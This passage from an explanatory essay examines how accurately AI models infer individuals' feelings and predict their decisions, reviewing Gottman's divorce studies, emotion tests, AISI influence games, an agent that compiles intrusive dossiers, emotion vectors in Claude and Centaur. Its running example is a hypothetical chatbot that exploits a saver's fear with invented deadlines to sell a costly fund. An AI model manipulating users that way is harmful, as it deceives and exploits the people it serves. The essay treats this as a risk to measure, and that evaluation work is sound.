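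The institute has a better example in another study, where Gottman and his colleagues picked out all seven divorced couples among 56. Always guessing "married" would have found none of them. The institute puts the odds of picking out all seven by chance at about four in a billion. That rules out blind guessing but not overfitting, because a computer given the list of divorces can fit a formula to those particular couples.

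Even if the 93.6% held up on new couples, a warning of divorce would often be wrong. Slate uses a divorce rate of 16% for couples married three to six years. At that rate, a formula with 93.6% sensitivity and specificity would flag about 204 of every 1,000 couples, and about 54 of those flagged would still be together. Slate's own calculation assumes 80% for both, which means only 43% of the flagged couples would have divorced. Richard Heyman, a psychologist who co-wrote a critique of Gottman's work, told Slate that Gottman's claim was like claiming to predict every individual stock, which is much harder than predicting the S&P 500.

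Other marriage researchers share the objection. *The Premarital Communication Roots of Marital Distress and Divorce* concludes that none of the studies in this line of research predicted outcomes before they were known, and refers readers to a 2001 paper by Heyman and Slep. The Gottman Institute disagrees, saying that six of Gottman's seven studies were predictive because in each he started with a hypothesis about what leads to divorce, predicted who would divorce, then followed the couples and checked his accuracy. The institute says only the first study, from 1980, searched for patterns after the fact.

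At least one later paper on divorce by Gottman is an exception. The abstract of *A two-factor model for predicting when a couple will divorce* (2002), which he wrote with Robert Levenson, calls the model "post hoc" and puts the word "predict" in quotation marks. They developed it from the 21 couples who had divorced, out of 79 followed for 14 years.

Arfer and Luhmann point out that prediction in the statistical sense needn't be about the future, as long as the model was not fitted to the data it is tested on. That condition matters more than timing, which is what much of this dispute is about. Gottman could have run a fair test on decades-old videos if his equation came from different couples. Filming couples years before they divorce doesn't make the test fair if he chose the equation after the divorces. Starting with a hypothesis about contempt or disappointment helps, but the researcher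 must also fix in advance how much weight each behaviour gets and what score counts as a prediction of divorce.

The institute's account implies that Gottman wrote down which couples would divorce before he knew the outcomes. If he did, a dated list would show that those studies made their predictions in advance. The institute says that other groups have replicated some of his divorce predictions, but it doesn't give their accuracy. A replication could confirm that contempt is more common in marriages that fail without showing that anyone can predict which marriages will fail. I expect Gottman's variables to help somewhat in predicting divorce, but the published accuracy figures don't show how much.

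### The 90% claim for Thorsten-4

The startup millionways claims 90% accuracy for its model, Thorsten-4. Customers supply a person's interview transcripts, emails or chats. The model rates that person on 50 traits, such as motivation and response to stress, and simulates how they might react in different situations. The company says the underlying research involved more than 7,000 participants and that psychologists annotated more than 35 million words, MoveTheNeedle.news reports.

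The 90% could be an AUC, as in the Facebook study, or a score relative to some estimated limit, rather than a share of correct predictions. It is unlikely to be a correlation with a personality test, because even if people's scores on the test correlated at 0.80 when they took it twice, a perfect measure of the trait would correlate with those scores at only about 0.89.

An average over 50 traits could also hide large differences between them. Kosinski and colleagues' results ranged from excellent for gender to barely better than chance for life satisfaction. A model could also pass the company's check against psychological assessments but fail its check against later behaviour, because the two measure different things.

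MoveTheNeedle.news cites an earlier meta-analysis of more than 85,000 people, in which counts of different kinds of words explained about 5% of the variation in personality traits. That is a correlation of about 0.22, enough to identify which of two people scores higher on a trait 57% of the time. A language model may well do better because it can use context that word counts miss, but the 90% the company claims would be a very large improvement if the tasks are comparable.

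Unlike Gottman, millionways has enough participants for a convincing held-out test. If it set aside 1,000 of them and made one yes-or-no prediction about each, 90% accuracy would have a 95% confidence interval of about 88% to 92%. It would first need to decide what the model predicts, because its research page says Thorsten does not infer intent, while the launch announcement says Thorsten-4 predicts intent.

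The model's success in research interviews might not carry over to the settings where customers use it. Several executive search firms have compared its assessments of candidates with their own, but agreement wouldn't show that either was right, since a candidate's confident manner could raise both. To test the model's accuracy, the firms would have to record its forecasts at the interview, hide them from the managers who later rate the new employees, and compare the forecasts with those ratings. They would also have to hire some candidates the model rated poorly, to learn whether it was wrong about them.

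## How can a test tell whether a model reads what a person feels or hides?

A prediction that the saver is frightened is harder to check than a prediction that she will divorce, because nobody else can observe her fear. The researcher needs an answer key, a set of answers to count as correct. For emotions, it usually comes from the person's own report, observers, signs in the face or body, or experts.

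These sources can disagree about the same person at the same moment. Suppose the saver writes that she is "fine with a bit of risk" and ticks "calm" on a questionnaire. Three people who read her message label it "anxious". Her wristband records a fast pulse, which may be because she has just climbed the stairs. According to one psychologist's theory, people facing a loss they can't control typically feel fear. A chatbot that guesses "anxious" would be right if scored against the readers' labels but wrong if scored against her own answer.

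| Answer key | What a high score shows | Why it may not match her feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Her own report | The model predicts how she describes her feelings | She may forget, lack the right word or prefer not to say |
| Observers' labels | The model interprets her as other people would | Observers have only what she shows them |
| Face or body | The model detects an expression or physical arousal | People fake expressions, and excitement also raises the pulse |
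| Expert consensus | The model knows what people usually feel in her situation | She may be unusual |

In studies of exploitation, a person's own report of what she feels is probably the best single standard for judging a model's reading of her, but it is least reliable when she is hiding something. Researchers can partly make up for this by also recording what she does. For example, she may say she is calm about an investment fund but then check its price five times a day.

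In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments*, Gemini 3.5 Flash rated nine kinds of emotion in remarks from therapy sessions, and six human observers rated 450 of the same remarks. Agreement averaged 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It was about 0.80 for disgust and enjoyment but 0.73 for sadness, which people express less distinctly. These results support using Gemini in place of a human rater, but they don't show whether a client who sounded content really was.

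Tests of facial expressions have a similar problem. In one standard set of photographs, the people are actors, so the correct answer is the expression the photographer asked for, which may differ from what the actor felt. According to EMHIC Global's *Can AI Read Human Emotions?*, GPT-4o correctly labelled 86% of the faces in this set, Gemini 2.0 Experimental 84% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 74%. The models often mistook fear for surprise.

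### Story questions with agreed answers

The best-known high scores come from tests that psychologists wrote for people. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six language models five tests of emotional intelligence, the ability to understand and manage emotions. Each question describes a short scene and offers several answers. The models, which included ChatGPT-4 and DeepSeek V3, took each test ten times in December 2024 and January 2025. They averaged 81%, while people in the original validation studies averaged 56%.

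| What the test asks | Where the answer key comes from | Random guessing | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How someone should deal with a bad situation | Experts | 25% | 52% | 78% |
| Which emotion a situation would cause | Theory of how people evaluate events | 20% | 60% | 78% |
| Which two emotions a character feels | Theory and earlier research | 20% | 67% | 85% |
| How you would think about a setback at work | Theory of healthy and unhealthy coping | 50% | 56% | 86% |
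| How you would respond to an upset colleague | Theory of conflict management | 20% | 45% | 75% |

The random-guessing figures follow from the scoring rules. In the setback test, people choose two of four thoughts and get half a point for each healthy one, so random choices score 50% on average. People scored only 6 percentage points higher, but this may understate what they know about coping, because the test asks what they themselves would think. Someone who knows that brooding is unhealthy may honestly answer that they would brood. A model has no such habits to report, so the comparison favors the model.

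The models may also have seen some questions before, because the full lists for three of the tests are online. But memory is unlikely to explain all of their results, because they did best on the setback test, whose questions are under copyright. Schlegel and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests, including the correct answers, and gave both versions to 467 people, who scored 63% on the new tests and 62% on the originals.

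Although the overall scores were nearly tied, scores on individual tests differed widely in both directions. On the test about dealing with bad situations, people scored 93% on ChatGPT's version and 69% on the original. On the test about pairs of emotions, they scored 47% on ChatGPT's version and 68% on the original. A low score could mean that ChatGPT wrote harder questions or that it marked questionable answers as correct, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

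In one of the original questions, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker has to say what Alfonso most likely feels. The sensible answer is relief. A real Alfonso might regret never standing up to the supervisor, but nothing in the question would reveal this. A model can therefore get full marks by knowing what people typically feel. That knowledge would help a chatbot choose words to calm or frighten a typical saver, but the test can't show whether the chatbot would notice that a particular saver is different.

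### Working out feelings from goals and expectations

Another approach is to infer what someone wanted and expected, then compare that with what happened. Neuroscience News' *Decoding Emotions* describes such a model by MIT researchers. They used the British game show *Golden Balls*, in which two contestants secretly choose to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that contestant takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything.

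The model has three parts. The first, called inverse planning, infers a contestant's wishes and beliefs from their choice to split or steal. The second compares the outcome with those wishes and beliefs. The third uses the comparison to predict 20 emotions, such as joy, guilt and envy.

Inverse planning uses probability to infer people's motives from their actions. Suppose 40% of contestants care only about money, and 80% of them steal. The other 60% care about fairness, but 30% of them steal because they are afraid of being cheated. Of 100 contestants, 32 steal out of greed and 18 out of fear, so someone who steals has a 64% chance of being greedy. If the other player turns out to have split, a greedy contestant will probably be delighted and a fearful one will probably feel guilty. The model weights each possible reaction by the probability of the motive behind it, and it can adjust these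 probabilities using a fact about the contestant, such as their occupation.

This approach can predict an emotion before the event that causes it, which a manipulative chatbot would need to do. For example, it would have to predict how the saver will feel if it tells her that an offer ends tonight, because it can read her reaction only after sending the message. The MIT researchers found that the desire for money was not enough to explain the emotions that observers expected. Concern for fairness and reputation mattered for nearly every emotion.

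On new data from the show, the model matched observers' predictions much better than earlier models had. But those predictions also served as the correct answers, and the researchers stress that they modelled how people reason about each other's emotions, not how people actually feel. If observers wrongly assume that every winner is happy, the model would have to make the same mistake to get a perfect score.

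### Empathic accuracy

Tests of empathic accuracy check judgments of a person's feelings against that person's own moment-by-moment report. In a typical version, researchers film someone telling an emotional story from their life. The storyteller then watches the recording and continuously rates how good or bad they felt while speaking. Other people, the judges, watch it and rate how they think the storyteller felt. A judge's score is the correlation between the two sets of ratings, so judges do well if their ratings rise and fall with the storyteller's.

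*Reading between the lines* (Oded, Rubin and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4, Claude and Gemini with 127 students on stories of this kind. The models and some of the students read only the transcripts, while the other students watched the videos and could see the storyteller's face and hear their voice. The models were at least as accurate as the students for both positive and negative emotions.

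This is better evidence than the story questions because real people lived through these events. It suggests that a chatbot may not need a camera to follow someone's feelings, at least when that person is describing them. But people who tell a researcher about an emotional experience usually want to be understood, so the result may not apply to a saver who is embarrassed about how little she knows and writes as if she were comfortable.

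A correlation also leaves out how strong the feeling is. If a storyteller's distress goes from 2 to 3 to 4 on a seven-point scale and a model guesses 5, 6 and 7, the correlation is a perfect 1. A chatbot with that score would detect when the saver became more worried but might mistake mild concern for panic.

### Typical feelings and this person's feelings

Even real people's reports can reward a model for knowing only what is typical. If someone's story moves from a wedding to a funeral, almost any reader could guess the direction of their feelings. Suppose four savers rate their worry from 1 to 7 after the stock market falls, and again after it rises:

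| Saver | Worry after a fall | Worry after a rise |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 4 |
| Average | 5 | 2 |

A program that guesses 5 after every fall and 2 after every rise has a high correlation, 0.69, with these eight ratings, even though it gives every saver the same two guesses. It is badly wrong about saver D, who owns no shares and worries about missing out when prices rise. Identifying her would be especially useful to a chatbot selling the expensive fund.

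To isolate what a model knows about individuals, researchers can measure how much it improves on the group average:

improvement = 1 − (model's average error ÷ group average's error)

Here the group average is off by 1.25 points per rating, so a model that is off by 1 point improves on it by 1 − 1 ÷ 1.25, or 20%. A model that predicts only typical ratings would score about zero. In a real test, the average should come from other savers, because including D's own ratings moves the average closer to them and makes it slightly too accurate.

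Researchers can also give the model B's messages, ask it to predict D's feelings, and compare its accuracy with when it uses D's own messages. If it does equally well, D's messages didn't improve the predictions. Researchers should also report results separately for people who, like D, react unusually, because a good average could come entirely from people who react as expected.

Many studies of emotion prediction can't show whether a model reads what a particular person feels or hides. *GPT-4 accurately predicts human emotions at phenomenological and neural levels* (Suominen, 2026) reports ratings of 48 emotions and other aspects of feeling from 519 people who viewed emotional videos and images. GPT-4 rated the same material as if it were a participant. This is aggregate prediction, even though the human ratings came from individuals. Ratings made this way can match the average viewer's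 very closely, but they can't explain why one viewer found a scene sad and another found it funny.

### Games with a hidden answer

Researchers can sometimes choose the hidden information themselves. If a game gives a player a secret, researchers already know what it is and don't have to rely on an observer's judgment or a theory to infer it.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has compared people and models in a guessing game. The game is part of a research programme that has involved more than 80,000 participants over two years, according to AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026). The reported results cover 5,060 conversations and 35 models. People guessed correctly 53% of the time, and the best frontier model (one of the most advanced general-purpose models) did so about 57% of the time. An open-weight model, which anyone can download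 and modify, reached up to 74% after fine-tuning (extra training on examples).

How good these scores are depends on the number of possible answers. If there were two equally likely answers, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, would be 0.06 for people, 0.14 for the best frontier model and 0.48 for the fine-tuned one. People and frontier models would do little better than chance, while the fine-tuned model would be almost halfway from chance to a perfect score. With four equally likely answers, even people would score well above the 25% expected by chance.

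The best frontier model's lead over people could also be luck, depending on how many conversations each model judged. If the 5,060 conversations were split evenly among the 35 models, each would have judged about 145. The top scorer would then be expected to reach about 62% by luck, even if every model's true accuracy were 53%. If every model judged all 5,060 conversations, a 4-point lead would be unlikely to be luck.

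The 17-point gap between the best frontier model and the fine-tuned one is harder to dismiss, and suggests that the conversations contained clues that people and ordinary models mostly failed to use. A tester who tried only unmodified models would have underestimated what someone could build, which is a problem for safety testing in general. The fine-tuned model may have learned to read people in general, or only how players of this game give themselves away. Testing it on a different game would help to tell which. Chiron, the model trained on records of human behaviour, lost most of its lead over other models when it was tested on unfamiliar subjects.

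Getting someone to reveal a secret is different from inferring it. Gausen's *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* describes other AISI experiments in which 16,000 people played social deduction games, where players try to work out each other's secrets. Participants had an incentive to withhold information from AI partners. Gausen calls AI systems "superhuman" at extracting secrets in these games.

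This may not contradict o3's poor results when it had to discover a target's knowledge and values. A talkative person may give away a secret to a partner who reads people badly, and o3 often failed even to ask. To separate skill at getting people to talk from skill at reading them, researchers could have one model hold the conversation, then ask other models and people to guess the secret from the transcript. If everyone guesses correctly, the first model was good at getting people to talk, and the guessing was easy.

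### Hidden dislike

*Lie detection and language models*, by the pseudonymous blogger Philosophy bear (2026), tested whether a language model could tell how people really felt about someone, including when they pretended otherwise. It used recordings of 80 people who each chose someone they liked and someone they disliked. Each person described both truthfully, then pretended to dislike the first and like the second. One recording was faulty, which left 319 statements. With enough information, the model's accuracy reached up to 94%.

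The answer key is unusually clear because the speakers' instructions determine which statements are false. However, 94% is the best result, and accuracy depends heavily on the information the model is given. If a model has one speaker's true and false statements side by side, it only has to decide which sounds less sincere, much like in the paired cases in the Facebook study. The saver's chatbot might have only one statement and no information about whether it is false. Researchers made the recordings in 2017, so the model's training text may have included transcripts.

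The speakers lied because a researcher told them to, and they lost nothing if someone caught the lie. A saver who hides her debts from a lender has more reason to lie carefully, but she may also be more nervous. It isn't obvious which would matter more.

### Disagreements nobody voiced

Sometimes a person hides something without meaning to. *Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies conversations that end with the participants seeming to agree, though they understand the plan differently. In its example, a manager tells an engineer to learn Torch, a programming tool, and the engineer agrees. The manager means an old version that the client uses, but the engineer studies the modern one.

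People can't report such a disagreement because they don't know it exists, so Liu and colleagues had a model read the conversation and write multiple-choice questions about what had been agreed. Each participant answered separately. If the manager chose the old version and the engineer chose the new one, their answers revealed the disagreement without an observer having to judge what either was thinking.

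To measure how many disagreements models miss, the researchers used GPT-5.4 to write conversations with disagreements planted in them. Their test set had 300. Another model, Gemini-3-Flash, played the participants and answered the questions. Scores combined precision, the share of a model's questions that exposed a planted disagreement, with recall, the share of planted disagreements it found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

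The best of the nine existing models, GPT-5.4, had an F1 score of 49.5%. Its precision was 44.7% and its recall was 57.7%, so it missed about two in five disagreements. When it listed the disagreements directly instead of writing questions, its F1 fell to 32.2%. Every model scored higher when writing questions, by 13.5 points on average.

Training helped a small model a lot. The researchers' own model scored 51.8%, compared with 28.0% for Qwen3-8B, an existing model of similar size. But it beat GPT-5.4, the best general model, by only about 2 points, a much smaller lead than in AISI's game. Liu and colleagues attribute the difficulty to private context, the goals and assumptions that never came up in the conversation. A model can't reliably infer that the manager means the old version if nothing in the text indicates it.

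The test conversations were artificial, but the researchers also tried their trained model in 18 real meetings with 43 people. The model exposed an average of 2.89 disagreements per meeting that the participants confirmed they had not voiced. Nobody had a complete list of the disagreements in those meetings, so we don't know how many the model missed.

A chatbot with access to the internet may be able to find some of the missing context. Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, built an AI agent that compiles a dossier on a person from sources anyone can query online. It matched professional investigators in answering intrusive questions about consenting volunteers, at an eighteenth of the cost. Volunteers rated their dossiers highly accurate, and their median estimate of how long the work would have taken a person was 30 hours. The agent found that two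 of one volunteer's relationships had overlapped, and the volunteer confirmed an infidelity they had thought was "well hidden".

A person's confirmation is strong evidence that a model got a fact right, such as an address or a past relationship. It is much weaker evidence for a statement like "you sometimes doubt yourself", because most people would agree with it. Researchers can test for this problem by asking each volunteer to also rate someone else's psychological profile, without saying whose it is. A profile that fits strangers equally well contains little information about the individual.

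### Representations of emotion inside models

All these tests score what a model writes or chooses. A model might detect the saver's fear and still reply with a neutral list of funds. Researchers can look for signs of that detection in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did this with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each one. They then calculated an "emotion vector", a pattern of activation associated with that emotion:

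emotion vector = average activation for that emotion's stories − average across all emotions

They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text. They measured how strongly an emotion was represented at a given point in a new conversation by how closely the activations there matched that emotion's vector.

The vectors responded to emotions that users implied but didn't name. A message about a dog's death activated the "sad" vector, and one about a break-in activated the "afraid" vector. In another test, the user reported taking a painkiller, and the researchers changed only the dose. The activations differed between safe and dangerous doses, so the model was not just reacting to emotional vocabulary.

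Researchers can also change the activations and observe the effect. When Sofroniew and colleagues added the "blissful" vector while the model processed a description of an activity, its preference for that activity rose by an average of 212 points on the Elo scale used to rank chess players. Adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. These experiments concern the model's own stated preferences, which needn't involve feelings, but a similar experiment could test for exploitation. Researchers could strengthen or weaken the "afraid" vector while a chatbot processes the saver's message, then check whether this changes how often it invents a deadline. That would show whether the chatbot uses its representation of fear to choose a sales tactic, which is hard to learn from its replies alone.

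These vectors don't solve the answer-key problem. The model wrote the stories itself, so its vectors reflect what it associates with each emotion word. The vectors also track whichever emotion is relevant at that point, which might belong to the user, to someone the user mentions or to the reply the model is about to write. All twelve of the researchers' example messages activated "loving", including the one about the break-in, though someone hiding from a burglar clearly doesn't feel that way. The researchers connect this with the model's tendency to reply with empathy.

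*Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* estimated from a model's activations which of four age groups it associated with its user. When a different user took over unannounced, the age group estimated from the activations usually changed within one or two turns. The researchers also asked the model to state the user's age group, to study whether it was aware of what it had inferred.

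Researchers could make the same comparison for emotions by collecting the saver's own report of how she feels, the chatbot's stated guess and an estimate decoded from its activations. If the estimate matched her report better than the stated guess did, a test based on answers alone would understate what the model had detected. The estimate would also have to predict new people's reports better than the group average does. Researchers would then need to alter the activations and see whether the chatbot's answers change, because a program trained to decode activations may find information that the chatbot never uses.

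## How well do models predict what a particular person will decide?

Researchers usually test this by giving a model some of a person's past answers or choices and scoring its predictions of the rest. Suppose the saver has made 40 choices between a sure sum and a gamble. A researcher could show the model the first 30 and ask it to predict the last ten. Or the researcher could reveal each real choice before asking for the next prediction, which makes the task easier because the model always has her most recent choice.

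The type of record matters too. If it contains earlier choices from the same task, a good score may only show that the model can continue a pattern. Predicting from an interview or from answers about other subjects requires the model to apply information about the person to a new question. The saver's chatbot would need to do this, because she has never bought a fund before.

### Centaur

The best-known model tested on records of the same task is Centaur, described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Nature*, July 2025). The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta, on Psych-101, a dataset of 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments. People did tasks such as choosing between slot machines, accepting or refusing gambles, and memorising letters. The researchers turned each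 person's session into a text containing the instructions, what the person saw and every key they pressed. They then trained extra parameters, equal in number to 0.15% of Llama's own, so that the model gave a higher probability to the keys people pressed. This took about five days on one graphics processor.

In each experiment, the researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. For each choice by a new person, Centaur saw everything that person had done so far and gave a probability to each option. The researchers reported the average log score, where lower is better:

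| Model | Average log score | Probability that would give this score |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
| Specialised cognitive models | 0.56 | 57% |
| Llama without the extra training | 0.58 | 56% |

The last column shows the probability a model would have to give the person's actual choice every time to get the same score. The specialised models are formulas that psychologists wrote for particular tasks, such as prospect theory for gambles. Centaur beat them in all but one of the experiments where both were tested.

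That comparison put the formulas at a disadvantage. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that psychologists usually fit a formula to each person separately. Binz and colleagues instead fitted one set of parameters to everyone in the training group and applied it to the new people. A formula fitted this way treats everyone as equally averse to risk, for example, while Centaur could adjust its predictions to how cautious a new person's earlier choices had been.

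Centaur also did well in some experiments it had not trained on. It had trained on a task about spaceships looking for treasure, and when the story changed to magic carpets, it scored 0.51 (lower is better), compared with 0.61 for the cognitive model and 0.63 for Llama. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) finds that larger models predict choices in Psych-101 no better than small ones but transfer better to new tasks.

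Live Science's *New AI system can 'predict human behavior in any situation'* reported that Centaur predicted how people would think and behave with 64% accuracy. That figure comes from one game in the *Nature* paper and is not an average over the 160 experiments. (It matches the 64% in the table only by coincidence.) In that game, participants predicted what other people, or an artificial agent, would do in four economic games. Centaur took the place of a participant and was right about people 64% of the time and about the artificial agent 35% of the time. The game tested whether Centaur behaved like the participants, who also did worse with the artificial agent. If participants were right about people 64% of the time, Centaur would have failed to imitate them by scoring 93%.

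### Centaur's critics

For predicting individuals, the most important criticism of Centaur is that it may rely on patterns in people's sequences of choices and largely ignore what they are choosing between. For example, someone who has pressed J five times will probably press it again, whatever option J stands for. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu found that Centaur beat the cognitive models even when they removed the psychological task from its input. When they instead removed the person's earlier choices, Centaur did worse than the cognitive models in some tasks.

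In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition*, Liu and Ding (2026) changed the text given to Centaur on the four tasks it predicted best. In one condition they deleted the instructions, in another they replaced them with an order to always answer J, and in a third they deleted everything except the list of keys the person had pressed. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were deleted or replaced, and on two of the four when it had only the list of keys. But it did significantly better with the original text than in any of these conditions, so it was also using information about the task.

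Some of the evidence for this criticism is in the *Nature* paper itself. For two experiments, Binz and colleagues estimated a noise ceiling, the best score possible given people's inconsistency. Centaur exceeded it by a wide margin. They explain that Centaur can use patterns across a person's choices that the standard estimate ignores. When they made Centaur predict each choice without seeing the others, it only matched the specialised models and got about halfway to the ceiling.

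Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking* notes that Liu and Ding did not address Centaur's success with people outside its training data. That success doesn't rebut their criticism, because new people also tend to repeat their choices. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science that four tasks are too few to refute the wider research programme, but that the critics had shifted the burden of proof.

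Using sequences of past choices is legitimate when the aim is prediction. A betting company can profit from using a customer's habits to predict whether they will place another bet, even if it doesn't understand those habits. But the saver has no run of similar choices about investment funds, so Centaur's scores are little evidence of how well it would predict a decision like hers.

Namazova and colleagues raise a different problem. A model can predict each next choice well and still be unable to imitate a person from start to finish. They use a game with two slot machines, one paying out 80% of the time and the other 20%. After 50 rounds, the payout rates swap. A rule that always predicts the person will repeat their last choice is right in most rounds, since people usually stay with a machine that pays. But if the rule is used to generate all the choices itself, it never switches machines,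 even after the payout rates swap.

Centaur had a milder form of this problem. It predicted individual choices in the game better than Llama did, but when it played using its own earlier choices, it adapted to the swap less well, and in some runs it never switched. A simple learning formula simulated the "people" in this test, so the test doesn't directly compare Centaur with humans. In a second game, which used human data, people explored more when they had more rounds left, but Centaur didn't. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur explored this game much as people do, but they used a different measure of exploration. On the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where players must work out an unstated rule that keeps changing, a specialised model predicted people better than Centaur, which had not trained on that test.

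This weakness matters most when a chatbot plans ahead. To choose between two ten-message sales pitches in advance, it would have to simulate the saver's replies to both, because it wouldn't have her real ones yet.

Other critics object to Centaur as a theory of the mind. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and his colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times were very different from people's. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that predicting behavior successfully does not mean explaining it. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, makes a similar case and notes that, before *Nature* published the paper, Binz and colleagues toned down their claim to have built the first unified model of human cognition. These objections would matter a lot to a psychologist, but less to a company that only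 wants to know who will buy its fund.

Binz and colleagues had not responded to questions from Live Science about Liu and Ding's paper when Live Science published its article. Two searches found no published reply to the critics, but Marcel Binz did give Namazova and colleagues feedback on their evaluation.

Psych-101 has little information about its participants, such as their age or personality, so Centaur's predictions about a person rely mainly on their choices in a single session. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) introduces Psych-101's successor, Psych-201, which has 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people and includes ages, nationalities and questionnaire answers. Researchers could use models trained on it to test whether such information improves predictions when a person's earlier choices are already available.

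### Simulated copies of 1,052 people

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) started with much more information about each person. The researchers recruited 1,052 Americans, chosen to resemble the country in age, race, region, education and politics, and had an AI interview each of them for two hours. The script, which sociologists had written for another project, began by asking for the person's life story, and the AI added follow-up questions as it went. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words.

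The researchers simulated each person by giving a language model the whole transcript and telling it to answer questions as that person. The real person answered the same questions, including 177 from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. The person answered them all again two weeks later.

The simulations matched 68.85% of people's survey answers exactly, while people matched 81.25% of their own earlier answers. The well-known figure of 85% is a normalised accuracy, calculated by dividing the first number by the second. Random guessing would have been right 27% of the time, because the questions had 3.7 options on average.

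The interviews made the simulations much more accurate. Simulations given only a person's age, gender, race and politics had a normalised accuracy of 71%, or about 58% before normalisation. Simulations based on a paragraph that people wrote about themselves did no better, at 70%.

A transcript can help by stating the answer to a question or by giving clues to it. In a later analysis, Park and colleagues found that the interviews stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For example, if someone is a full-time student, a model can infer that they are unlikely to have a supervisor at work. Getting such answers right is prediction in the statistical sense, but it involves very little foresight about what someone will decide.

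### Digital twins and differences between people

Later studies have used questionnaires instead of interviews. Peng and colleagues tested twins from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of more than 2,000 Americans who each answered over 500 questions. Although the original twins had a normalised accuracy of about 88%, *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) notes that they reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects tested, such as people's tendency to respond differently when the same choice is worded differently.

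The twins were also poor at distinguishing one person from another. Peng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.197. If answers follow bell curves, this means the twins would correctly predict which of two people scores higher only about 56% of the time. Another version of their paper, *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), compares this correlation to the one between height and intelligence.

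The same paper explains why other twin studies report much higher correlations. Peng and colleagues take one question at a time and compare people. Others take one person at a time and compare questions, which rewards a model for knowing what people in general prefer. Suppose two savers rate how much they care about three things, from 1 to 7:

| | Safety | Low fees | Excitement |
|---|---|---|---|
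| Saver A | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Saver B | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Model's guess for both | 6 | 5 | 2 |

Across the three questions, the model's predictions have a correlation of more than 0.99 with A's ratings and 0.84 with B's. But the model predicts the same ratings for both savers, so its predictions don't show which of them cares more about safety.

### Predicting averages without predicting anyone

Models have been much more impressive at predicting aggregate results. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Nature*, July 2026) tested GPT-4 on 70 randomised survey experiments, each with a nationally representative American sample, covering 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 simulated many different Americans responding to the message each group saw, and the difference between the groups' average simulated answers was the predicted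 effect.

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, used a slightly different version of the archive and found a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects. The predictions were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. GPT-4 can't have memorized all the results, because many of the studies came out after its training data ended.

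None of the simulated Americans was a copy of a real participant, so the study couldn't test whether GPT-4 knew how any particular person would respond. A model could predict every average exactly and still know nothing about individuals. Suppose researchers show an inflation warning to 100 savers and a neutral message to another 100, and a model predicts who will buy the fund:

| | Warning | Neutral message |
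|---|---|---|
| Savers who bought | 60 | 30 |
| Savers the model said would buy | 60 | 30 |
| Buyers it correctly identified | 36 | 9 |
| All correct predictions | 52 | 58 |
| Correct predictions if shuffled, on average | 52 | 58 |

The model predicts both groups' averages perfectly, so it also correctly predicts the warning's effect of 30 percentage points. But within each group, its predictions for individual savers are no more accurate than if they had been shuffled among those savers.

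Conversely, a program that predicts that everyone who sees the warning will buy, and nobody else will, is right about 130 of the 200 savers, compared with the model's 110. But it also predicts that the warning will raise sales by 100 percentage points, more than three times the true effect. Simulations of real people also exaggerate effects. When Park and colleagues reran their simulations with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the version given the most personal information overestimated the effects of five experiments by a median factor of 4.9. The predicted effects still correlated at 0.92 with the real ones, because correlation doesn't depend on their overall size.

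Some models never learn from individual records. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) presents one that correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3% of the time, such as whether older people support a policy more than younger people do. A statistical model using demographic facts was right 76.8% of the time. Someone who saw only the 84.3% figure could easily mistake it for the model's accuracy in predicting individuals.

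*BehaviorBench* (2026) avoids this confusion by ranking models separately on how well they predict individuals and how well they predict the distribution of a population's answers. It ranks them by win rate, the share of other models that a model beats on a task, so the top model for predicting individuals could still be only slightly better than a simple rule.

### The best individual-level results in 2026

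The strongest published results with a clear baseline come from Park and colleagues' rerun with Claude Opus 5.5. They gave the model each person's interview together with their survey answers, leaving out the questions it had to predict. The "simple rule" below is the most common answer for the survey and the group average for the other two tasks. The last column is the share of the gap between the simple rule and the person's own consistency that the simulation closed:

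share of gap closed = (simulation − simple rule) ÷ (person's own consistency − simple rule)

| What the simulation predicted | Simple rule | Simulation | Same person two weeks later | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
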